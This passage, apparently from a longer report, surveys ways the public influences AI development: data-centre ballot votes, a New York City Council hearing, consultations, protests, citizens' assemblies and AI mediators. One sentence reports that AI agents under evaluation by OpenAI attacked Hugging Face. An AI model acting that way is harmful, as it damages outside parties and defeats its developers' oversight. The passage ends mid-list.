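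Residents can get a measure onto a local ballot fairly easily if they have help. A coalition of lawyers and volunteers worked with more than a dozen Ohio communities on the wording of their measures, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Getting a measure onto a statewide ballot is much harder. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to ban data centres with a monthly demand above 25 megawatts. It needs valid signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the last race for governor. High turnout in November raised that threshold from 413,387 to more than 459,000, and volunteers had gathered about 150,000 signatures since April, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

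Officials also can't ignore the results of local votes. In Piqua, Ohio, residents banned data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta a year earlier. But most projects that already had permits will go ahead. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has placed a moratorium on new data centres, and Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has proposed a conditional one. Conserve Ohio wants a full pause of at least 12 months because it thinks a conditional moratorium would leave the state open to new data centres.

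### Whether a vote on a building affects model safety

If enough places refused to host data centres, AI development would slow down, because developers need them to train and run their models. Someone who wants that slowdown could therefore reasonably vote to ban data centres.

A ban on data centers is a poorly targeted way to make AI safer, because it treats a company that tests its models carefully the same as one that doesn't, and either company can build elsewhere. Local officials considering a project may see plans for power lines and cooling water, but they have no reason to ask for a system card, which describes a model's safety testing.

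The industry's response also focused on data centers. One trade group announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment, and local power and water supplies. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition said companies needed to build trust with communities before starting construction. Neither response would give residents a say in how AI models are tested.

Local opposition to data centers could affect model safety more if a state government used it to bargain. For instance, a state could offer permits or electricity connections only to operators whose customers publish independent safety tests. Developers might challenge such a condition in court, because planning law is meant to regulate land use. But the condition would at least link voters' power to refuse data centers to the concerns some of them have about model safety.

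### A ten-hour hearing in New York

A city council can question AI developers about their models even if it has no power over where they train them. On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council met to examine the risks of AI. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* records a session of just over ten hours with 106 speakers, presumably including council members as well as witnesses. BetaNYC is a civic technology group whose director testified.

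New Yorkers can usually speak at council hearings for free, but they get only a few minutes each and may have to wait for hours. They can also send in written testimony. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by contrast, agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker, Julie Menin, in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Menin had invited senior executives. The companies sent Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, and policy staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

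The council also heard from former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had attracted worldwide attention a few weeks earlier, said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that the former employees described a reckless culture at the companies. Council members could check the companies' answers against this testimony.

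Menin asked each company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the reply "flippant at best". Dwyer also said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can control them. Critics can judge OpenAI's next model against that standard, which she stated publicly and under oath.

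New York City Public Advocate Jumaane Williams, an elected watchdog over the city government, asked AI companies which guardrail they would resist most (*NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS*, 2026). The question was shrewd because companies routinely say they welcome regulation, and an honest answer would identify the rules that might change what they do.

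Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend a New York City Council hearing on AI safety despite a subpoena, but testified on 16 October after the council threatened further legal action. At the October hearing, a former employee, Devin Kim, said that only three of the company's 200 technical staff had worked on safety training during his time there. He alleges that the company fired him for raising concerns. The company's representative said she knew nothing about his allegations or his dismissal, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

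Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes several bills the council is considering. One would forbid companies to sell or deploy certain AI models in the city unless a third party has validated them and a human operator can shut them down. Companies could pay up to $25,000 for each violation. Another would let any member of the public complain to a city department that a company had broken the city's AI rules, and receive 25% of any money the city recovered.

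The complaints bill would create the kind of channel that Cohen and Suzor recommend, since a resident could use it without an invitation from the company. The validation bill would affect an actual AI safety decision, although a developer might fight it in court or withdraw a model from the city. Neither bill had become law when the council held the October hearings.

The council has shown that it can regulate software. In November it voted 44 to 5 to ban businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same goods, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. That vote was on a separate bill, so it isn't evidence that the October testimony changed anything.

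### Comments on the American AI Action Plan

A written consultation lets far more people take part than a hearing does. In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan and gave people until 15 March to send them. Anyone could reply by email. It received just over 10,000 comments from companies, universities, trade associations, campaign groups and individuals. Many of the individuals were artists and writers who objected to developers using their work as training data.

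OpenAI asked the government to protect developers from a patchwork of state laws and to preserve their freedom to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic asked it to strengthen the testing of models for national security threats. AI safety campaigners wanted more research on understanding and controlling advanced systems.

The plan, released in July 2025, directed a federal centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and recommended research on interpretability and control. It also suggested that agencies consider a state's AI rules when allocating certain funds, a milder form of what OpenAI had asked for. It did not settle the copyright question, although Trump said in a speech on the day of its release that developers couldn't be expected to pay for every article their models learn from.

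These similarities don't prove that the comments influenced the plan, because the administration might have chosen the same policies without them. The administration didn't explain which suggestions it had adopted or rejected, and it had no legal duty to do so. American agencies normally have to respond to significant comments when they make a binding regulation, and a court can strike the regulation down if they don't. A policy plan isn't a regulation, so the artists had nobody to appeal to when the government ignored them.

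### Drafting the European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a safety decision, because it describes how developers should assess and limit severe risks. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part, including developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, and an opening consultation drew about 430 submissions. Participants could comment on three drafts before the final version.

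Joining was free, but participants needed the time and expertise to read long technical drafts and reply within a few weeks. A large company can assign several lawyers to this work, while a small charity may have one person to do it alongside everything else.

Participants also had unequal access, as developers had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that civil society had to compete for attention in large online meetings. Developers had some claim to extra meetings because they would have to carry out the commitments, but the same argument would justify extra meetings for the people the commitments are meant to protect. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest because it thought the draft neglected threats to reliable information.

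Because the drafts were published, it is easier to check whether comments changed the text than it was with the American plan. The third draft moved several risks to fundamental rights onto a list that developers could choose whether to consider. Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament objected. Under the final code, developers must again consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but the four risks that all signatories must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The critics seem to have won a partial concession, though the drafts alone don't prove who caused it.

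Companies could also refuse to sign the finished code, so campaigners might spend months improving a provision that one of the largest developers never agrees to follow. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both must still obey the AI Act itself.

### PauseAI, StopAI and small protests

People can protest without being invited to take part. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to stop the training of more powerful AI systems until they can be made safe. It holds legal demonstrations and encourages members to contact politicians. Turnout is usually small. A march through London's King's Cross in February 2026, which PauseAI helped to organise, drew a few hundred people and was one of the largest protests of its kind up to that point.

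One of PauseAI's smaller protests was about a late safety report. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published the full safety report only weeks later, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul to be transparent about safety risks. In June, about 60 protesters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and it did not change its policy.

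StopAI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most things a person can. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest, risking jail and a criminal record, but OpenAI did not stop developing its models. The protesters hoped to use the resulting trial to put the danger of extinction before a jury. In November 2025 an investigator for the public defender's office walked onto a stage in San Francisco to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena in the case.

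Some evidence from climate protest suggests that a disruptive group can help a moderate one. Researchers surveyed the same people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose slightly among those who became more aware of the protest. StopAI might help PauseAI in the same way, but most people have probably never heard of StopAI, whereas Just Stop Oil was in the national news for days.

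Protests can also add pressure to hearings. Before New York's October hearing, people demonstrated outside City Hall against AI and data centres. Council members already planned to question the companies, but the demonstration reminded them that some voters were paying attention.

### Unions, churches and broad coalitions

Union members can put pressure on companies by stopping work, which most protesters can't do. In 2023, about 11,500 film and television writers in the United States went on strike for 148 days. Their new contract bars studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. This is one of the clearest victories anyone has won over AI, but the strike cost the writers months of income. The contract governs how studios use AI, but the developers that train the models weren't parties to it.

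Unions have had less success influencing the rules for AI developers. SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, supported SB 1047 in California, but the governor vetoed it. Hollywood actors can stop a film by refusing to work on it, but they can't stop the release of a model that way.

Churches can reach people who would not join a technology campaign. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published an open letter urging Trump to win the AI race without creating machines that nobody can control. Evangelicals are an important part of Trump's electoral support, so he has more reason to listen to them than to most AI researchers. There is no sign that the letter changed his policy.

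A much broader coalition formed a few weeks later, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Unions, child-safety groups, musicians, 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors opposed the proposal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. The coalition's members only had to agree that states should be able to enforce AI laws, so those who cared about deepfakes could work with those who feared extinction.

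That victory was about who may regulate AI, and it only partly lasted. The vote gave states time to act, and California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, but in December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Campaigners have continued to build alliances across party lines, including through the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026. Such an alliance is much harder to hold together in support of a detailed safety law, because its members would have to agree on what the law should require.

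### A court case in Chile

Courts give reasoned decisions, which none of these campaigns could demand. In 2019 residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, began campaigning against a data centre that Google planned to build there. The country was in a long drought, and the original design would have used a lot of groundwater for cooling. Google obtained an environmental permit in 2020, and opponents challenged it.

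In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told the authorities to reconsider the project in light of climate change. That September, Google announced it would start again with a new application and an air-cooled design. The residents needed legal help and about five years to change the company's plan.

The residents could do this because Chilean law required a permit, the permit required evidence about water, and opponents could ask a court to examine it. A frontier model usually needs no permit before its release, so people who object can rarely force anyone to give reasons for releasing it. If governments required a permit, opponents could ask whether the regulator had considered the right tests, just as the residents asked about groundwater.

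### How the channels compare

| Channel | Who can enter | Cost to an objector | Decision it can change | Whether anyone must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US congressional elections | Registered citizens; US donors can add money | Little to vote; millions to run a major campaign | Federal laws that bind developers | Winners face voters again, but need not reply |
| Local ballots on data centres | Local voters; organisers who gather enough signatures | Volunteer time and legal help | Whether and how a company may build | Officials must apply a binding result; approved projects often continue |
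| New York City Council hearing | Residents, experts and invited or subpoenaed companies | Free, but with long waits and short speaking times | City laws on selling and using AI | Companies can be compelled to appear; the council need not act on testimony |
| Comments on the US AI Action Plan | Anyone | Free, apart from the time to write | Federal AI policy | No |
| Drafting of the EU code | Organisations and experts who registered | Months of technical work | How signatories assess and limit risks | Drafters published new versions, but did not owe each participant a reply |
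| Protest | Anyone who can take part safely and legally, or accepts arrest | From an afternoon to a criminal record | Any decision, but only through pressure | No |
| Strikes | Workers in the affected industry | Lost income | How an employer uses AI | The employer must bargain where the law requires it |
| Chilean environmental court | People with a legal right to challenge the permit | Years of work and legal help | A building permit | Yes, the court must rule and give reasons |

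## Citizens' assemblies and other panels of ordinary people

The organisers of a mini-public invite people at random, brief them on a question and ask for their judgement. They want to know what the wider public would think after a few days of studying it, because people who testify at a hearing or march on a company's office usually hold strong views already. Governments, schools, banks and other bodies have held more than 1,000 of these panels worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*. Companies, governments and researchers have also held panels on AI.

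### From an invitation to a recommendation

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held over two weekends in November 2025. Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking part of the country. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire. Of those, 177 were willing to come for all four days, and the organisers chose 40.

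People who volunteer for a panel differ from those who don't. In the Swiss case, 49% of the volunteers had higher education, compared with 44% of everyone who filled in the questionnaire. Organisers correct for this with stratified selection, a lottery that gives people from under-represented groups a better chance of being picked.

If 200 people volunteer for a panel of 40 and 120 of them have degrees, a simple lottery would typically pick 24 graduates. If only 40% of the population has a degree, a representative panel needs 16 graduates, so the organisers draw 16 names from the 120 graduates and 24 from the other 80 volunteers. A graduate then has about a 13% chance of a place, compared with 30% for anyone else. Real panels have to match age, sex and other traits at the same time, so organisers usually use software for the calculation. In the Swiss assembly, selecting members this way reduced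 the share with higher education to 37.5%.

Members next learn about the subject, ideally from speakers who disagree with one another. The Swiss members heard from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and from two members of parliament, among others. They met in small groups with trained facilitators to discuss what they had learned, sorted their concerns into eight clusters and cut these to five. On the last day they wrote 20 proposals, editing the final wording together on a large screen.

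A panel should end with a response from the body that commissioned it. The Swiss members addressed half their proposals to policymakers, but no authority had agreed to respond.

### Assemblies, deliberative polls and opinion maps

The members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations. A citizens' jury works the same way with fewer people. In a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed, participants instead discuss proposals written by the organisers. They answer the same survey before and after, so the main result is how their opinions changed. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, describes such polls as little more than an interactive survey, because participants can't write proposals together. However, a poll can include hundreds of people and compare them with a control group, which assemblies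 rarely do.

Participants in an opinion-mapping exercise never meet. On Polis, the best-known platform, each person writes short statements and votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Software then groups people who vote alike and finds statements that all the groups support. This makes Polis cheap to run on a large scale. More than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish consultation in 2024, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026). But participants don't have to hear from experts or answer objections, so Polis mostly records opinions they already held.

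### What companies have asked

Anthropic used Polis in 2023 to let the public write rules for a chatbot, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public a say in technology. The invitation, reproduced in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers had screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

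The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of doing so. They then ranked the rest by "group-aware consensus". Polis had found two groups of like-minded voters, so the score for each statement was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other:

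*consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)*

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. If group A contains 80% of the participants, a statement supported by 95% of group A and 60% of group B has 88% support overall, but it scores only 0.57 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes, even though slightly fewer people support it overall. The formula therefore stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The organisers set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

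Anthropic trained one research model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. The known effect on Anthropic's products is small. In March 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

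Meta has held several Community Forums, which are deliberative polls run with Stanford. The October 2023 forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants spent a weekend on video calls considering 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots may be humanlike, offensive or romantic.

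In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, with 503 participants in the United States and India. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before acting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes these findings approvingly but doesn't commit the company to any specific change.

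In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on an online exercise in which about 1,000 Americans ranked their concerns about AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot answers, then compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI made some changes to the document and explained why it had rejected others, such as allowing more political content tailored to individuals. This was a survey without discussion, but OpenAI gave participants a clearer response than Meta gave the people in its forums.

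### What governments and other organisations have asked

The campaign group Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI, in which eleven members of the British public followed the debates around the Bletchley summit in November 2023. They attended the AI Fringe, a week of public events in London, but not the summit itself. They asked for citizens to have a place in national and international AI governance.

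In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, its government brought together 60 people chosen by lot for three weekends to discuss how the EU should handle AI. It presented their conclusions as a contribution to the EU's plans.

Later that year, an Irish patients' organisation convened a jury of 24 people on AI in healthcare. The jury called for strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes how researchers asked a jury of Brussels residents about a narrower problem, the use of AI to distribute electricity during shortages.

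Of these panels, Taiwan's was most closely followed by a law. In March 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberative poll of about 450 people on AI and the reliability of online information, including fraudulent advertisements with fake images of celebrities. In July, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. The government was already under pressure over these scams, so it might have passed a similar law without the panel.

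The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, regular online rounds in which about 1,000 people in dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's answers. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round, planned with the organisers of the Industry-Wide Forum, on how far people would trust AI agents.

### How much power the panels had

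Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban renewal programmes, published a "ladder of citizen participation" in 1969 to distinguish real influence from the mere appearance of it. The two lowest of its eight rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to win people over or change their attitudes. Above these are informing, consultation (officials ask for opinions but do not promise to act on them) and placation (citizens advise, but officials decide which advice is acceptable). People share or hold power only on the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

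| Panel | Organiser | People | Subject | Known result | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 | Rules for a chatbot | One principle added to Claude's rules | Consultation |
| Risk ranking, 2023 | OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 | Concerns about AI | Findings published | Consultation |
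| Community Forum, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | 1,545 | Principles for chatbots | Findings published | Consultation |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Connected by Data | 11 | Debates around the Bletchley summit | Recommendations published | Consultation |
| Citizens' panel, 2024 | Belgian government | 60 | AI in the EU | Passed on as a contribution to EU plans | Placation |
| Deliberative poll, 2024 | Taiwanese government | About 450 | AI and online information | Law on advertising a few months later | Placation |
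| Citizens' jury, 2024 | Irish patients' organisation | 24 | AI in healthcare | Recommendations published | Consultation |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 a round | Attitudes to AI | Findings published | Consultation |
| Model Spec survey, 2025 | OpenAI | Over 1,000 | Chatbot behaviour | Some changes, with reasons for refusals | Consultation |
| Citizens' assembly, 2025 | EPFL AI Center | 40 | AI in Switzerland | 20 proposals published | Consultation |
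| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Stanford and six companies | 503 | AI agents | Findings published | Consultation |

By this reading, none of the 11 panels rose above placation. But the ladder has a weakness as a standard. Arnstein was writing about poor neighbourhoods that wanted control over local programmes, where the people taking part were the people affected. Giving the final word to forty people picked by lottery would take power away from everyone who was not picked.

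### Whether to build or release a model

None of the 11 panels in the table asked whether a company should build or release a dangerous system. The company panels asked how chatbots and agents should behave once people were using them. The public panels asked about AI in general or in one area, such as healthcare. OpenAI's risk ranking came closest, because a list of the public's concerns could influence which dangers a company tests for.

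The Industry-Wide Forum shows how much this choice of subject matters. Participants considered safeguards for a finished product, and wanted agents to ask the user for approval before acting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face eight months later had no customer to ask, because OpenAI was still evaluating them in its own test.

Members themselves may also leave the subject out. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly chose its own five issues, and none of its 20 proposals deals with testing or releasing the most powerful models. In its preamble, the assembly asks only for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. This outcome isn't surprising, since Switzerland has no frontier developer and the assembly's experts had talked about open models, Swiss projects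 and digital sovereignty.

Ordinary people could judge part of a decision to release an AI model. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from August 2026, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear for a given benefit, a decision that doesn't require them to diagnose a technical incident. For example, a panel could decide how strong the evidence of safety must be before a release, and leave evaluators to find out whether a particular model meets that standard.

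### What changes when people deliberate

Meta's forum made people somewhat more favourable to AI. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country, from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. Agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose in all four countries, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. The views of people who had and hadn't used chatbots generally converged, though in Brazil they diverged on whether a chatbot may be offensive.

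The forum had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys without deliberating. Chang and colleagues compared how the two groups' ratings of the proposals changed, which is better evidence than a before-and-after survey alone. But only 39% of the people invited to the forum finished the study, compared with about 74% of those assigned to the control group. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually open to changing their minds, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of who attended.

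In Germany, the two groups gave significantly different ratings to 13 of 36 proposals before the forum began, and the participants were more opposed to romantic relationships with chatbots. The differences were mostly small, and in the other three countries the groups differed on no more than three proposals.

Another deliberative poll tested the effect of knowledge more directly. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, summarises a controlled experiment on using AI to resettle refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive of using AI for these decisions after learning about each case.

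The Swiss members ended up more favourable to AI too. Some people may fear AI because they don't understand it, but the shift could also reflect what participants were taught. The organisers of these panels were technology companies, or universities that work on AI or on deliberation, and they chose the material. Participants might also have warmed to AI because they enjoyed the event. To test the effect of the material, researchers could brief one randomly chosen half of a panel with material approved by developers and the other half with material approved by the developers' critics, then see whether both halves moved in the same direction.

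### Who chooses the question, the members and the experts

Cohen and Suzor's complaint that the company sets the agenda fits the company panels well. One remedy is to let citizens choose the subject. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 people drawn from earlier assemblies has chosen topics for new ones since 2019, and the regional parliament must discuss the results with them. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) also mentions permanent mini-publics in Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen. This works in a region with its own parliament, but no developer has offered anything similar. Citizens with an open agenda also may not choose the question that safety campaigners would, as the Swiss assembly shows.

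A stratified lottery corrects some of the bias caused by volunteering. In Switzerland it removed the surplus of graduates. It did less for people on the political right, who were 11% of those who answered the questionnaire, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the final panel. In a panel of 40, the difference between 11% and 8% is about one person. A lottery can balance only the traits that organisers measure. The Swiss members were unusually regular voters, which nobody had tried to correct. Meta's forum had the same problem. Its organisers weighted the results by age, sex and education, but only 9.4% of the people first interviewed took part. Organisers can bring in more reluctant people by paying them and covering childcare, but they can't make anyone attend.

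Experts can steer a panel without intending to. The Swiss members rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11. Yet in one proposal they asked the state for lasting funding for AI research, and named as examples EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. Members may have had good reasons for this, but they had learned about AI from a professor at EPFL, which would benefit from the funding.

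The usual remedy is to have people with different interests check the briefing. The Industry-Wide Forum asked academics and campaign groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, to vet its materials. There is also some evidence that panels can resist pressure. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research which found that elites can't easily manipulate them through framing. But that research is about such panels in general, and doesn't show what happens when the elites also paid for the panel and wrote the proposals.

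Organisers can also leave out disagreement when they summarise a panel's views. The consensus formula in the Anthropic exercise was designed to drop the statements on which the two groups differed most. Huang and colleagues partly made up for this by publishing the anonymised votes and the statements that divided the groups, so outsiders could check what was missing. The Swiss report gives each proposal's final wording but not how many members voted for it. Organisers could publish vote counts and let the losing side write a short dissent at almost no cost.

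Even a well-organised panel disbands when its work is done. A union can still call a strike next year if management ignores it, but 500 strangers who met on a video call may not know each other's names and have no organisation through which to respond. This form of participation may suit a company partly for that reason. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* criticises AI research for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation, and notes that AI developers fund work on them.

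### Why some assemblies change the law

Ireland's assembly on abortion is the usual example of success. In 2016 the parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people and a judge to consider several subjects. Over five weekends, members heard about abortion from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had experienced unwanted pregnancies. They recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum (*The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026).

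Climate Assembly UK had a similar design but far less effect. Its 108 members met over six weekends in 2020 to discuss how Britain should reach net zero emissions. Of those who voted on the subject, 80% wanted people who flew more often and further to pay more tax on flying. The government never introduced such a tax, and in 2023 it halved the duty on domestic flights.

Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned the British assembly, and they could question ministers but not make policy. The Irish parliament, which commissioned the Irish assembly, could call a referendum itself. It had also agreed in advance that a committee would study the report and that the government would respond to every recommendation.

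A duty to respond can't fully explain why the Irish assembly's work on abortion led to a referendum, because the same assembly also recommended fixed-term parliaments and no referendum followed. The organisers, rules and right to a reply were almost identical for both topics. But abortion had a large campaign behind it, while few people were demonstrating for fixed-term parliaments. Many politicians also wanted a way to settle an issue that divided their own parties. The assembly probably helped bring about a change that was already possible, and it might have achieved little without the campaign.

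Leaders also don't always keep their promises to these panels. President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but he later rejected some and weakened others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such assemblies, claims that France has implemented more than 60% of the 149 proposals. The environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10% that the government had taken up unaltered by 2021. The totals depend largely on whether weakened versions count. Members founded an association to follow what happened to their proposals, and in early 2021 they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

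Panels on AI have mostly lacked what helped in Ireland. Their organisers either had no power over the decision or had made no promise about it, and few people were campaigning for the recommendations. There is also little popular demand for the panels themselves. A British petition for a citizens' assembly on AI with binding recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. It needed 10,000 for a government reply.

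Ireland may hold another citizens' assembly, this time on AI. A parliamentary committee recommended one in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and again in its second in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The assembly could report to the Irish parliament, but Irish law alone can't control what a company in California trains.

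### Proposals to give a panel real power

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen at random, who would serve two-year terms after three months of training. They would select three sets of rules for AI models from those submitted by developers, by researchers or through public petitions. A company could ignore all three, but then it couldn't sell its models to the federal government. This would put the council near the top of Arnstein's ladder, because companies would lose money by disregarding it. However, its rules would cover only how models behave, so a model could follow them in conversation while being capable of helping someone build a weapon.

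Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, calls for a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, including whether to slow it down. The assembly would be independent of developers and governments. Landemore and Tang compare the race between the United States and China to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but each will stop cooperating if they expect the others to. Each side therefore needs to know that the other is keeping its word. Outside evaluators could check this, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators that the companies brought in. Landemore and Tang hope that an assembly drawn from all of humanity would be a witness everyone could believe.

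The argument depends on whether governments would see the assembly as neutral. The Chinese government might distrust a panel whose experts mostly came from American universities, and the US government might suspect Chinese members of following their government's instructions. The organisers would also need permission to invite people at random in countries that restrict political discussion. A smaller trial would be easier to arrange. The Living Library summarises options from Connected by Data that include having citizens review AI summits and scientific reports. The UN's next dialogue on AI governance, in New York in May 2027, could give such a panel an official audience.

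## AI systems that mediate debate or speak for people

Citizens' assemblies, whose members are drawn by lot, leave out almost everyone who will have to live with the decision. They typically have 50 to 200 members, according to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues that AI should help more people deliberate. One assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, as *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out. Deliberation can also be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and campaigners helped to rewrite the rules and widely praised the result. But the work took 20 years, while frontier AI developers release new models every few months.

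James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, describes this difficulty as a trilemma. Ideally a process would count everyone equally, include as many people as possible and have them think carefully, but these goals conflict. An election is equal and inclusive, but voters don't have to think carefully about their choice. A mini-public is equal and thoughtful but includes very few people. Some researchers hope that AI can make it possible to meet all three goals at once.

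### Mediators and representatives

An AI mediator works between people who are taking part in a debate. It may summarise their opinions or draft a statement they could all accept. An AI representative learns a person's views and then takes part in the debate in that person's place.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) explain in *Habermolt* why researchers want AI that speaks for people, beyond mediating between them. Even with a fast mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An AI representative spares them that work, but it can misstate their views when they aren't checking.

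Some AI mediators only suggest wording. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested one such assistant with people arguing about politics online. The partners of people who received suggestions had a better opinion of the conversations, but participants' views on policy didn't change.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known mediator does much more. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. The procedure has five steps:

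1. About five people each spend five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted votes and shows people the most promising drafts.
4. The participants rank these drafts themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
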